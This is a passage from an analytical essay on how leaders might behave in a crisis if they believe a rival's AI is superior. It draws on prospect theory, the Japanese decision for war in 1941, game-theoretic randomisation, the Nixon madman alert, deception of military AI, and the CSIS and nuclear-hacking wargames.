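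Levi and Whyte (1997), in *A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions*, analysed transcripts of the Japanese leaders' deliberations and found that the riskiness of the policies the leaders recommended varied systematically with the reference point they used. The leaders saw their alternatives as a choice between losses, and Levi and Whyte conclude that the group went to war to avoid losses that otherwise seemed certain.

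Japan's decision to go to war can also be read as rational, without any special psychology. Japan had bought most of its oil from the United States, and without it the navy would eventually be unable to fight. Japanese planners expected their fleet to shrink from about 70 per cent of American tonnage in late 1941 to about 30 per cent by 1944. If war was coming anyway, it was better to fight before the balance got worse. Moltke used the same preventive logic in 1914. Scott Sagan, in *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988), described a long argument among leaders who found both options terrible, and he did not consider them irrational. They hoped that early victories and German success in Europe would persuade the Americans to settle.

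That September, Admiral Nagano Osami, the navy's chief of staff, compared Japan to a patient who would slowly decline without an operation and might be saved by a dangerous one. The remark fits both readings, since a leader might say this because he found a sure loss unbearable or because he had correctly worked out that the gamble offered the best odds. The transcripts are similarly weak evidence. A general who wanted war for other reasons would also have described withdrawal as a loss, because that was the best argument for his policy.

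Prospect theory also explains less of the decision than it first seems to. Suppose the army's leaders put the chance of defeat at 90 per cent. With the theory's 1992 parameters, they would fight only if defeat was less than about a third worse than withdrawal. If they compared average outcomes instead, they would fight only if it was less than a ninth worse. Their willingness to gamble to avoid a loss therefore makes a little difference, but not nearly enough if defeat was as much worse as Kobayashi thinks. Either the army felt that leaving China was almost as bad as losing a war to America, or it thought its chances were much better than one in ten. Kobayashi concludes that prospect theory makes war the army's inevitable choice, but that is too strong. Most of the explanation has to come from why withdrawal felt so terrible, and Kobayashi's history of the army's ambitions is better evidence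 on that than the theory is.

In 1941, Japan's leaders believed that the United States was far stronger in steel, oil and shipbuilding, though not in decision-making, and they still did not back down. Their example is a reason to doubt that a leader convinced of a rival's superiority will give way. It also suggests considering what a leader has already sacrificed, since Japan had fought for years and lost many lives for the territory in China it was asked to give up. A leader who had made no such sacrifices for the island would probably find it easier to leave.

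### Whether politicians gamble like everyone else

The basic findings hold up well in large samples. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put the original 1979 choices to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little except the currency. The results replicated for 94 per cent of the items, though the effects were somewhat weaker. Of the 13 contrasts between choices that they took from the 1979 paper, 12 came out as Kahneman and Tversky had reported. This is strong evidence about people in general, but heads of government are an unusual group, and the closest to them that researchers have tested are politicians.

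Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave serving members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel a version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. In the original, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Half the participants read the same options described as deaths, so the safe one means that 400 people die. The *Supporting Materials for 'Non-Representative Representatives'* report that 41 per cent of the 154 politicians chose the gamble when they read about lives saved and 80 per cent when they read about deaths. Among about 1,550 citizens, the figures were 36 and 71 per cent, so the wording affected the politicians' choices at least as much as the citizens'.

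Sheffer and colleagues also asked 382 politicians whether to put another $100 million into a disappointing business loan programme, and 84 per cent agreed, compared with 71 per cent of citizens. This resembles Tojo's reasoning about China less than it seems to, because the scenario included a forecast that the extra money would come back and cover the shortfall, so agreeing could be good sense. The politicians were also no more willing to continue after a $200 million loss than after a $50 million one.

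Other studies suggest that politicians show the same tendencies in a milder form. *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?* (Linde and Vis, 2016) found that Dutch members of parliament departed from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, in the direction prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people did. *How politicians make decisions under risk* (Fatas, Neugebauer and Tamborero, 2007) likewise found that expertise did not remove framing effects. An earlier version of that paper reported that politicians were less keen than students to gamble when facing losses.

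Vis and Stolwijk's *In 'A League of Their Own?'* compares 211 Dutch local politicians with 260 students and finds that their judgements were largely alike. It also reviews earlier work, including a meta-analysis by Joshua Kertzer in which experimental treatments affected elites and the public in mostly similar ways. One difference in that earlier work matters for the island, because Dutch members of parliament distorted probabilities less than students did. A leader with the 1992 value function who did not distort probabilities would stop gambling at a 54 per cent chance of losing instead of 64 per cent, and so would back down at the 60 per cent in the example. Politicians' thresholds probably fall somewhere between the two, so prospect theory may shift them by only a few percentage points unless the reference point changes too.

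Linde and Vis also found that votes shaped politicians' reference points more than policy did. A leader may therefore measure gains and losses from the last opinion poll rather than from the military balance. If the briefing on the rival's AI is secret and voters think the country is level with its rival, the leader may feel no political loss until the island is lost.

Historical case studies fit prospect theory. Rose McDermott argued that President Carter approved the mission to rescue American hostages in Iran in April 1980 because he was already facing losses, with the hostages still captive after five months and his popularity falling. The mission failed and eight servicemen died. She argued that President Eisenhower, by contrast, saw himself as doing well when Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956, and so avoided the risk of supporting them. Jeffrey Taliaferro's *Balancing Risks*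 (2004) found a similar pattern in great powers' interventions far from home, including Japan's in 1940 and 1941. Leaders took large risks to prevent losses of power or prestige, then persisted when the interventions went badly.

These studies explain decisions that historians already found interesting, usually because a leader took a risk. A fair test would also need to include leaders who felt they were losing and did nothing dramatic, and such leaders must be common.

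### Groups, stakes and convenient reference points

Prospect theory describes individuals, but groups such as cabinets and general staffs make many of the decisions in a crisis. Levy pointed out that nobody has a good theory of how a group's members combine their reference points. Groups are also prone to groupthink, in which members of a close circle suppress their doubts in order to agree. Kobayashi thinks that groupthink may well describe the Japanese meetings of late 1941, which makes it hard to tell from the transcripts how much loss aversion contributed. Kobayashi therefore studies the army alone, because its officers resembled one another. But even these officers were far from united. In 1938 the army's general staff planned to wind down the war in China, then gave in to commanders in the field.

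The objection is weaker for a president who can order a strike alone. But advisers still write the briefing, and one that begins "we have lost our lead" may produce a different decision from one that begins "the rival's AI is better".

The stakes in the laboratory are also tiny compared with war. Tversky and Kahneman respond by citing an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata, in which students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even for the largest prizes, the students valued a 5 per cent chance of winning at about three times its expected value, which supports the idea that people still overweight small chances when the stakes are high. But the students could only win money, so the experiment leaves open whether people gamble as readily to avoid disasters as they do to avoid losing $100.

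In a real crisis, the leader may have no safe option to compare with the gamble. Kobayashi cites Dale Copeland's point that governments sometimes face only extremely risky choices. If the rival may demand another island after this one, retreat is also a gamble, which removes much of the contrast that tempts the leader to stand firm.

Leaders also have to choose without being told the odds, unlike the students in the experiments. Tversky and Kahneman cite Ellsberg's finding that people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and green balls than on one that holds the two colours in unknown proportions. A leader who cannot judge what the rival's AI will do might therefore avoid a war that they would risk, at the same odds, against a familiar enemy.

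The most damaging objection is that scholars can choose the reference point after they know what happened. They can explain a risk by finding something the leader feared losing, and caution by finding a gain the leader wanted to protect. Studies of Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 show how easily this happens. Kobayashi uses the army's position in late November 1941 as the reference point, while Levi and Whyte, by Kobayashi's account, used the Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere, the empire that Japan still hoped to build. The theory can explain the decision with either one. The political scientist Jonathan Mercer has listed what can influence whether leaders see gains or losses, including the status quo, their aspirations and their emotions. His list helps historians look for a leader's reference point, but it also gives them more to choose from.

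Historians can reduce the problem by using documents to establish what leaders considered normal before the crisis, without looking at what they did next. Experimenters can avoid it by assigning the reference point themselves. In the test of the AI page, half of the people who read that the rival's AI is better could also read that the two sides were level until last year, and the other half that the rival has been ahead for a decade. Everyone would read the same estimate of the chance of losing a war. If prospect theory is right about leaders, people who read that their side was level until last year should be more likely to refuse to give up the island.

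## Acting unpredictably against a rival who can predict

A leader who thinks a rival's AI can forecast people's decisions may try to become harder to forecast. People call at least three different strategies "unpredictable". A leader can choose between moves at random, so that the rival gains nothing by studying the leader's habits. A leader who expects to lose can pick a plan with a wide range of possible results, because only luck will save the weaker side. Or a leader can try to seem irrational to frighten the rival into giving way. Believing that the rival predicts well is a good reason to randomise some decisions, but a poor reason to try to seem irrational.

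### Choosing at random

In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the player who wants them to differ shows heads 70 per cent of the time. A rival who knows this can show heads every round and win 70 per cent of them. If the player shows each side half the time, at random, the rival wins only half the rounds, however well it knows the player. Game theorists call choosing among actions at random with set probabilities a mixed strategy.

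John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 extends the idea to every two-player game with a limited number of moves in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Each player has a random mix of moves that guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent, and the opponent has a mix that stops the player from getting more. A player could make the best mix public without losing anything, as long as the next draw stayed secret. This should encourage a leader who fears the rival's AI, because data about the leader's character can't help the AI predict a random draw.

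The best mix of options is often uneven. Suppose the leader sends supply convoys to the island by a northern or a southern route, and the rival can guard only one. An unguarded convoy always arrives. A guarded convoy gets through 40 per cent of the time in the north and never in the south. If the leader always chooses the safer northern route, a rival that predicts this will guard it, and only 40 per cent of the convoys will arrive. If the leader tosses a fair coin, the rival does best to guard the south, and half the convoys arrive. The leader does best by choosing at random and going north five times in eight, because 62.5 per cent of the convoys then arrive whichever route the rival guards.

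Police at Los Angeles airport have used software since 2007 to randomise where they put checkpoints and dog patrols, so that attackers cannot predict them. Even without software, professional athletes come close to playing as game theory predicts. The economist Ignacio Palacios-Huerta examined 1,417 football penalties in *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003). Players scored about equally often whichever side they chose, and their earlier kicks did not help predict the next one. Mark Walker and John Wooders found in 2001 that top tennis players also won about equally often with serves to either side, but they switched sides too often for the sequence to be random.

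Ordinary people struggle to act unpredictably, and a machine can exploit their patterns. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a simple machine that played matching pennies against his colleagues. It looked for habits in how they responded to wins and losses, and it won about 53 per cent of nearly 10,000 rounds. Modern AI with years of data on a leader could presumably do better. To be unpredictable, the leader would therefore need a random device and the will to follow its result, and it is hard to imagine a defence minister telling parliament that a convoy sank because of a random choice.

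Randomising also helps only with choices that the rival has to answer before seeing them. It can help a convoy that sails at night on an undisclosed route, but not a mobilisation, which takes days and can be watched by satellite, so the rival can wait and respond to what it sees. Randomising does not hide a submarine or give the leader more time, so it does nothing against a rival whose AI is better at finding forces or acting quickly.

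### Random moves when both sides can lose

A crisis differs from matching pennies because both sides lose if it ends in a war that neither wants, so each side may gain when the other predicts it correctly. If two warships meet head-on in a narrow channel, they pass safely as long as both captains keep to the right. If one captain tossed a coin to be unpredictable, the ships would be on a collision course half the time. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972 to make such encounters safer. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests a similar agreement for military systems that use machine learning.

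Threats and promises also depend on the rival being able to predict what the leader will do. The rival will give up its claim to the island only if it expects war if it persists and peace if it stops. If the leader has a 30 per cent chance of attacking whatever the rival does, the rival has no reason to stop.

Random moves can also look like preparations for an attack. Suppose the rival's software puts the chance that the leader will attack in a given week at 2 per cent. It assumes that the leader's bombers go on alert before 90 per cent of attacks and in 5 per cent of weeks without one. The chance of an attack preceded by an alert is then 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, and the chance of an alert without an attack is 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049. If the leader orders an alert at random, the software raises its estimate of the chance of an attack to 0.018/(0.018 + 0.049), or about 27 per cent. In the earlier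 example of two governments that fear each other's first strike, the rival would strike first if it put that chance above 20 per cent.

If the bombers went on alert in half of all weeks, the rival would eventually learn to ignore the alerts, and another one would raise its estimate of the chance of an attack only to about 3.5 per cent. But the leader could then no longer use an alert as a warning, and the rival might strike before it had learned to ignore them. A real model may be cruder than this one. Horowitz notes that designers would have to train AI warning systems on simulated data, because there is no large set of real nuclear attacks to learn from. If a leader made an odd move that the simulations left out, such a system could give almost any estimate.

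A leader should randomise details that only matter in a fight, such as convoy routes and patrol times, and keep choices about war and peace easy to predict. Armed forces mostly do this already. But a rival may not be able to tell which kind of choice it is seeing. A submarine that leaves port on a random date to avoid being followed looks just like one that leaves because war is coming.

### Long shots for the weaker side

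A leader who expects to lose has a different reason to do something surprising. Suppose the leader's staff score the fight for the island by a margin that is above zero if their side wins. They expect a margin of −2 because of the rival's better AI. The possible results follow a bell curve around that average with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them fall within 1 of the average. The leader wins only if the result is more than two standard deviations better than expected, which has a 2.3 per cent chance of happening. A riskier plan with the same average but a standard deviation of 2 raises the chance of winning to 15.9 per cent.

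A leader who cares only about the chance of winning will prefer the second plan, even without enjoying risk. This preference doesn't depend on the tendency, predicted by prospect theory, to gamble when losing. Such a leader would even choose a plan that was worse on average. For example, a plan with an expected margin of −3 and a standard deviation of 2 has a 6.7 per cent chance of winning, nearly three times that of the safe plan.

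Competitors often take more risks when they are behind. Ice hockey teams that are a goal down in the last minutes swap their goalkeeper for another attacker. A 1996 study of American mutual funds by Keith Brown, Van Harlow and Laura Starks found that managers whose funds were behind at midyear increased the volatility of their investments more than managers who were ahead. The most precise evidence comes from weightlifting, where lifters announce the weight they will attempt, so researchers can separate the risk from the result. Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero found that lifters just behind the leaders took the most risk, and that those further back took less. If national leaders are similar, one who thinks the rival's AI is slightly better might gamble more than one who thinks the gap can't be closed.

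The analogy with sport fails when the size of a defeat matters. A hockey team that loses by three goals is no worse off than one that loses by one. In the example above, the riskier plan also raises the chance of a margin below −4 from 2.3 to 15.9 per cent. If a defeat that large meant a nuclear exchange, or losing the navy as well as the island, the country would be foolish to take the gamble.

The leader might take the long shot anyway. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) compares leaders with the managers of failing banks. A manager who will lose the bank anyway may make very risky loans, since a win saves the bank and other people pay for any further loss. Similarly, a leader who expects to be thrown out of office after any defeat loses little more from a disastrous one. This suggests that believing a rival has better AI is most likely to push leaders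 into long shots when their hold on power is weak. A leader who could stay in office after losing the island has much less reason to try one.

A leader also may not be able to widen the spread of results against this particular rival. A strange plan often has a worse average result and no better chance of success. And if the rival's AI helps its staff notice a surprise early and move reserves within minutes, the leader has less time to benefit from good luck. A long shot is worthwhile only if the rival's AI is good at ordinary fighting and poor at coping with surprises. That may well describe today's systems, but the leader would be risking a fleet on that assumption.

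### Seeming mad

In his 1959 lecture *The Political Uses of Madness*, Ellsberg argued that a blackmailer who seems mad can make even a suicidal threat believable. McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, distinguishes the two kinds of madness Ellsberg described. The opponent may think there is at least a 1 per cent chance of the blackmailer taking any given action, or may think the blackmailer is rational and consistent but has abnormal aims, such as not caring about the cost of war. Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant the argument as a warning about America's adversaries and did not recommend the tactic to American leaders.

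One per cent is larger than it sounds, because the rival's critical risk is only about 2 per cent with the payoffs in the earlier example of an all-out nuclear war. The rival should back down once it thinks the chance that the leader will start a nuclear war is higher than that.

Schelling's method, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance", is to raise a shared risk of war that neither government fully controls. This needs no acting. A rival whose AI can predict people might detect an act, but it can't expose a risk as fake when the leader really doesn't control it. Believing that the rival has such AI should therefore make a leader less inclined to feign madness and more inclined to give up real control, perhaps by letting local commanders decide when to fire, though that would be considerably more dangerous than pretending.

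During the Vietnam War, President Nixon tried to seem out of control. He reportedly told his chief of staff, H.R. Haldeman, to let North Vietnam hear that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, "and he has his hand on the nuclear button". Burr and Kimball (2015), who have collected the declassified records, trace the idea to President Eisenhower, who believed that his nuclear warning to China had helped end the Korean War. Officials who searched the files in 1965 found no documents showing such a specific threat.

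Nixon's first attempts were milder. In the spring of 1969 the navy practised laying mines in the Philippines so that Hanoi would think a blockade was coming. Hanoi did not react as Nixon had hoped, and he warned it to make progress in the peace talks by 1 November. White House staff drafted plans for an attack, including nuclear strikes on mountain passes. In October Nixon called off the attack, partly because of the antiwar protests planned for that autumn, and ordered a secret nuclear alert instead. From 13 to 30 October, American forces prepared more bombers for action, shadowed Soviet merchant ships on their way to North Vietnam and, in the last few days, flew B-52s armed with nuclear weapons.

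According to *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball 2002), the Pentagon wanted Moscow to notice the alert without being alarmed, and it did not tell its own commanders what the alert was for. Haldeman's diary for 17 October records that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wanted to "jar" the Soviets and the North Vietnamese. The alert was meant to get the Soviet leadership to press Hanoi for concessions.

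The alert produced no visible result. A CIA report of 27 October found no sign of acute Soviet concern. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained that he couldn't measure the alert's success because he did not know its objectives. State Department historians later read the whole classified record and still could not determine what Nixon had intended (Federation of American Scientists, *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*, 2011). He may instead have wanted to deter a Soviet attack on China during their border conflict. Seitz and Talmadge (2025), in *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work*, report some evidence that the Soviets interpreted the alert that way.

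The alert was also dangerous. The Pentagon had scheduled a nuclear command exercise called High Heels for the same period. An official of the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that the Soviets might intercept a practice message about using nuclear weapons, connect it with the real movements of American forces and create a "hazardous situation". The Pentagon cut the exercise back. Today, software built to merge intercepted messages with satellite images would make that connection in seconds, whether or not it was correct. Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, judge that the alert produced "the worst of all worlds", because it was ineffective and risky. A leader who signals through an army also makes the signal less predictable, because officers may not carry out orders as intended. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* describes how officers resisted some of the president's orders and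 carried out others more vigorously than the White House had asked.

Nixon's failed alert doesn't refute the theory, because he kept it so secret and so mild. McManus tested the idea more broadly, using news reports to measure which leaders had a reputation for madness. In her corrected results (McManus 2020, *Crazy Like a Fox?*), other states were more likely to start military disputes with leaders who had a strong reputation for madness, so that reputation weakened deterrence. Among 759 disputes that had already begun, a strong reputation made the other side more likely to respond with military action. A slight reputation made that less likely, but only when the leader's country held less than about 40 per cent of the two sides' combined military capabilities.

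The evidence for that exception, which would help a leader who has fallen behind, is fragile. McManus made an error in coding the two sides' relative military capabilities, and correcting it substantially changed this part of her findings. Her measure also compares general military capabilities, so it can't show whether a country that is behind only in AI would benefit.

McManus suggests the main problem is that nobody trusts a madman's promises. Seitz and Talmadge borrow an example from the political scientist Reid Pauly. People stop when a police officer says "stop or I'll shoot", but they have less reason to stop if she says she may shoot anyway. James Boys, who has written a book on the madman theory, defends it in the Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026). He credits the tactic with the trade agreement that President Trump reached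 with Mexico and Canada in his first term. But Trump has since reopened the dispute with Canada, as Seitz and Talmadge note, which gives other governments a reason not to sign the next deal.

The most favourable systematic evidence for seeming mad comes from the five survey experiments in Schwartz's *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023). He found that seeming mad gives a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign opponents but does the leader significant harm at home. In *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs*, a later Responsible Statecraft article about the 2025 tariffs, he argues that this harm weakens the threat itself, because foreign governments can see that the public won't support it for long. A rival with AI that reads opinion polls and market prices would presumably notice the weak public support sooner.

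McManus argues that madness works best for a leader when opponents think he has extreme preferences about one issue and is otherwise rational, which makes him predictable. Her example is Hitler in the 1938 crisis over the Sudetenland, the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. At first, foreign governments thought he was fixated only on uniting Germans, so they expected a concession to satisfy him. A leader who wanted the same advantage in a crisis over the island would want the rival's AI to predict, with great confidence, that he would never give it up.

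### Confusing the rival's AI

Leaders can also make the rival's AI less effective instead of changing how they make their own decisions. Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) argues that AI will help the side that hides at least as much as the side that searches. Karadeniz's 2025 review of the book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes Geist's "fog-of-war machines", which combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception to mislead the enemy.

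Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, sets out Geist's two reasons for doubting that more data will defeat such tricks. The first is that some of the data will be false, and software needs a theory of which reports to ignore, which it can't get from the same unreliable reports. The second is the amount of computing required. If each of 30 objects on a map could be a real launcher or a decoy, there are about a billion possible combinations, and with 60 objects there are about a billion billion. Each new report rules out some combinations but must also be checked against all the other reports. Lin accepts that this is a worst case, because software can often find a good approximate answer quickly. But the approximation is only as good as its assumptions, and a defender will try to make them false.

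Lin thinks the defender also has an advantage in practising, because a country knows its own launchers and decoys and can build an imitation of the rival's search to test which tricks work. The attacker has to plan without knowing the launchers and decoys. A case from Go shows how much this practice can matter. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program that normally beats the best professionals. He used an odd encircling strategy that other researchers would probably call poor play against a human. A second AI had discovered it by playing more than a million games against KataGo. A government cannot play a million games against a rival's secret software, so its tricks would be less reliable.

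Deception can make a crisis safer or more dangerous, depending on what the rival's AI gets wrong. If the AI can't tell real launchers from decoys, the rival can't be confident of a disarming strike, and the leader has less reason to fear one. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* attributes this view to Geist and presents it as a reason why nuclear deterrence may hold. But if the deception corrupts the rival's warning system or its estimate of what the leader intends, the rival may wrongly conclude that an attack is coming. Horowitz warns that AI early-warning systems could be open to such interference, including from third parties. The two effects are hard to separate in practice, because a rival whose launcher-tracking software suddenly fails may conclude that someone has blinded it before an attack.

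### Whether anyone has measured it

Nobody appears to have measured whether leaders, or people playing them, become less predictable because they think a rival's AI can predict them. The closest laboratory results give the idea little support, since people adjusted little, if at all, to machine opponents in the Colonel Blotto tournament and in the repeated game against algorithms. Players in the CSIS crisis games made probing moves, but probing is a way to learn about the rival and may be quite easy to predict.

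The convoy game would make a reasonable test. Researchers could tell half the players that the opponent has software that predicts their next route, and the other half that the opponent is guessing. After a hundred rounds, the researchers could run the same prediction program on everyone's choices to see which group is harder to predict. Players who think they face a predictor might be easier to predict, because people trying to look random tend to switch too often.

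## Wargames and surveys with security professionals

Most of the people in the laboratory games were students or online workers, but researchers have also run wargames and surveys with national security professionals. No participants in these studies were told that a rival's AI was better than their own side's. Some were told something close, for example that nobody knew what the rival's AI could do, or that the rival could hack their side's nuclear weapons.

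### The CSIS crisis games

The games that CSIS ran in early 2023 most closely resemble the experiment with the AI page. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, played the government of Green State, whose treaty ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons and could retaliate after an attack. CSIS used invented countries so that players' opinions about China or Russia would have less influence on their decisions.

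The researchers had scripted Purple to escalate in every round whatever Green did, but the players did not know this. The researchers randomly split the players into two groups in separate rooms. Their packets differed only in the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. One group, here called the informed group, knew what Purple's AI could do and that it was roughly on a par with Green's. The uninformed group knew that Purple had military AI but not how Purple's leaders used it.

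In the first round, each player chose three responses to the growing crisis from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options, scored from 1 (mild) to 6 (severe). Both groups combined several kinds of pressure, and the average severity of their choices was about the same. But the informed group chose the mildest options ten times, compared with four times for the uninformed group. The uninformed group chose options scored 3 more often, 23 times (60 per cent of its choices) compared with 14 times (36 per cent) for the informed group.

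The players' discussions suggest why. Informed players thought a weak signal was enough because AI-assisted networks would pick it up. Uninformed players were unsure what Purple could do and saw a firmer move as a way to find out. The same uncertainty led them to want more diplomacy and to suggest moving some ships and aircraft away from Purple to show that Green wanted calm.

Both groups wanted more surveillance of the area but worried that Purple's software might mistake it for preparation for war. Informed players thought this fairly unlikely. Wars are rare and extra surveillance is common, so software that has learned from the past should treat an increase as routine. For the same reason, a rival would eventually ignore bombers that went on alert every other week. This reasoning holds only if the software has learned from a realistic record.

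In the second round, Purple fired about 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange. Half got through, killing as many as 20 Orange troops and four military advisers from Green. Players now recommended a military response and chose whether it should disrupt Purple's sensors, communications, data processing, decision-support systems or weapons.

Informed players tended to favour attacking the processing and decision systems. They hoped to slow the crisis enough for people to think, and to make it harder for Purple to retaliate at machine speed. They were more wary of hitting the data centres, because these often share sites with power and telecommunications equipment and an attack could kill civilians. Uninformed players tended to favour attacking the weapons, since they could not judge what an attack on the software would achieve. Some also feared that cutting Purple's communications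 would leave its AI giving advice based on old information.

The third round was close to all-out conventional war. Purple struck airfields, ports, early-warning radars and satellites, tried to kill Orange's leaders and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green struck back. Informed players chose limited strikes that left Purple a way out, and some talked about signalling to Purple's algorithms as well as its leaders. Uninformed players hit back harder, though still without nuclear weapons, and argued that a strong response would end the fighting sooner.

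The researchers tested each difference between the groups, and only the one in the third round's military responses was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Round | Comparison | Informed group | Uninformed group | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kinds of pressure | Mixed | Mixed | No |
| 1 | Severity of responses | More mild signals | More mid-level probes | No |
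| 2 and 3 | Part of Purple's forces to disrupt | Processing and decision systems | Weapons | No |
| 2 | Expected reaction to Green's response | Limited conventional strikes | Limited conventional strikes | No |
| 3 | Expected reaction to Green's response | Conventional strikes on nuclear forces | Conventional strikes on nuclear forces | No |
| 3 | Military response | Limited strikes | Harder conventional strikes | Yes |

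### How much the CSIS games can show

The one significant result could easily be luck. If uncertainty about Purple's AI made no difference, each of the six comparisons would still have a 5 per cent chance of looking significant. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one looking significant would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. They probably aren't, because the same people made all the choices, so the real figure may be somewhat lower.

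The groups were also very small. If 14 choices were 36 per cent of the informed group's total, that group made 39 choices, or three for each of 13 players. The uninformed group's figures also imply about 13 players, so the choices of about three of the 29 players seem to be missing from the count. With 13 players in each group, a test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, such as about 24 per cent of one group and 76 per cent of the other ordering a heavy strike. The five comparisons that showed no significant difference are therefore weak evidence against a moderate difference.

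The difference between probes and mild signals may be due to chance, although it is what one would expect from people who want to learn about an opponent. Comparing 14 of 39 choices with 23 of 39 gives a p-value of about 0.04, but that calculation treats every choice as independent, and each player made three of them. The difference also appeared at a score of 3, which was one of six scores where a gap could have appeared.

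Another problem is that the players talked to each other. Suppose a persuasive retired general in one room argued for hitting back hard and five colleagues agreed. The statistics would include six aggressive players, although five of them were following one person's argument. The researchers would need many rooms, not just many people, to rule this out.

CSIS concludes that the balance of AI capabilities did not affect how players managed the crisis. That goes further than the design allows, because the games varied how much players knew about the balance, not the balance itself. A leader who has read the AI page believes that the rival's AI is clearly better. In one respect, this leader is more like the informed players than the uninformed ones, because the leader thinks the balance is known.

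How players would have reacted to the AI page depends on why the uninformed group hit back so hard in the third round. If they did so to find out what Purple could do, then already knowing that Purple's AI was better would have given them less reason to strike, and they might have behaved more like the informed group. But the researchers also describe the heavier response as a way to offset a gap in intelligence with conventional force. In that case, learning of a larger disadvantage could have made players even more aggressive.

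The script also had Purple escalate whatever happened, so a player who tried to calm the crisis faced the same missiles as one who didn't. The packet told Green to protect its ally Orange while limiting the risk of a wider war, so abandoning Orange would have meant ignoring the instructions. The games can show how hard people hit back when attacked, but they are a poor test of whether a belief about AI makes leaders back down.

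The researchers recommend larger games with more non-American players and different levels of AI capability, including games where the rival has more than Green. Those last games would be very close to the AI page.

### Two surveys of American experts

Survey experiments are much cheaper than wargames. Each person reads one version of a short scenario and answers alone, so a persuasive participant can't sway a whole group. But unlike wargame players, respondents don't face even simulated consequences for their choices.

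*Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two experiments with American national security experts. In one, the experts were less willing to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. The other described an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. Experts thought retaliation was more justified if the weapon used AI than if only human operators were involved.

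The first result suggests that people who don't trust machine analysis hesitate to act on it. This is mildly good news for the leader who has read the AI page, because the rival's generals may also hesitate when their advanced software recommends an attack. But the paper came out in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, and most of the experts had probably never worked with anything like the software that American forces used against Iran in 2026. Officers who have watched AI help find a thousand targets in a day may hesitate less.

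The second experiment is about a rival's AI that fails. Experts may have blamed the rival for letting an unreliable machine near people, and if so, a leader who thinks the rival's AI is excellent could be more forgiving. But I expect such a leader to be less forgiving at least sometimes, because they will find it hard to believe the failure was an accident.

 

Suppose the rival orders a deliberate attack in 1 of every 500 meetings between its armed drones and the leader's patrol boats. If the drones' software is crude and they fire by mistake in 1 of every 100 meetings, a deadly incident has about a 17 per cent chance of being deliberate. If the software is excellent and they fire by mistake in only 1 of every 1,000, the chance is about 67 per cent. A leader who overestimates the rival's AI could therefore mistake an accident for an attack and retaliate. Neither experiment tested this.

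The surveys also compared AI with people and did not compare good AI with bad, so the experts had to rely on their own assumptions about how well the AI worked. Those assumptions matter because theories of how states behave often depend on what leaders perceive, or misperceive, about a rival's actions, as the Cato Institute's *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making* notes in its summary of the research.

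### When a rival can switch off a country's nuclear weapons

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a larger set of wargames that tested a different software advantage, the ability to hack an enemy's nuclear command system. The games ran over two years with 580 players in 115 teams, at sites including the US Naval War College, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. About 71 per cent of the players were American, and just over half had at least 15 years of professional experience. About 16 per cent described themselves as nuclear experts, and 18 per cent were students or early in their careers.

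Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of Our State and divided up jobs such as head of state and defence minister. Its neighbour, Other State, had equal forces, including nuclear weapons. In the first crisis, Other State stirred up an uprising in a border region of Our State, declared the region its own and threatened to use any means to keep it. In the second, Other State invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first. Teams wrote a plan for each crisis, choosing from 16 possible actions, and then each player answered a survey.

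The researchers randomly gave each team an exploit, a vulnerability, both, or neither. An exploit was a way to hack into Other State's command system and stop it from launching nuclear weapons. A vulnerability meant that Other State could do the same to the team. The two descriptions used nearly the same words. Either attack would probably work, but nobody knew for how long.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Used the exploit, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
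|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | – | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | – | 0% |

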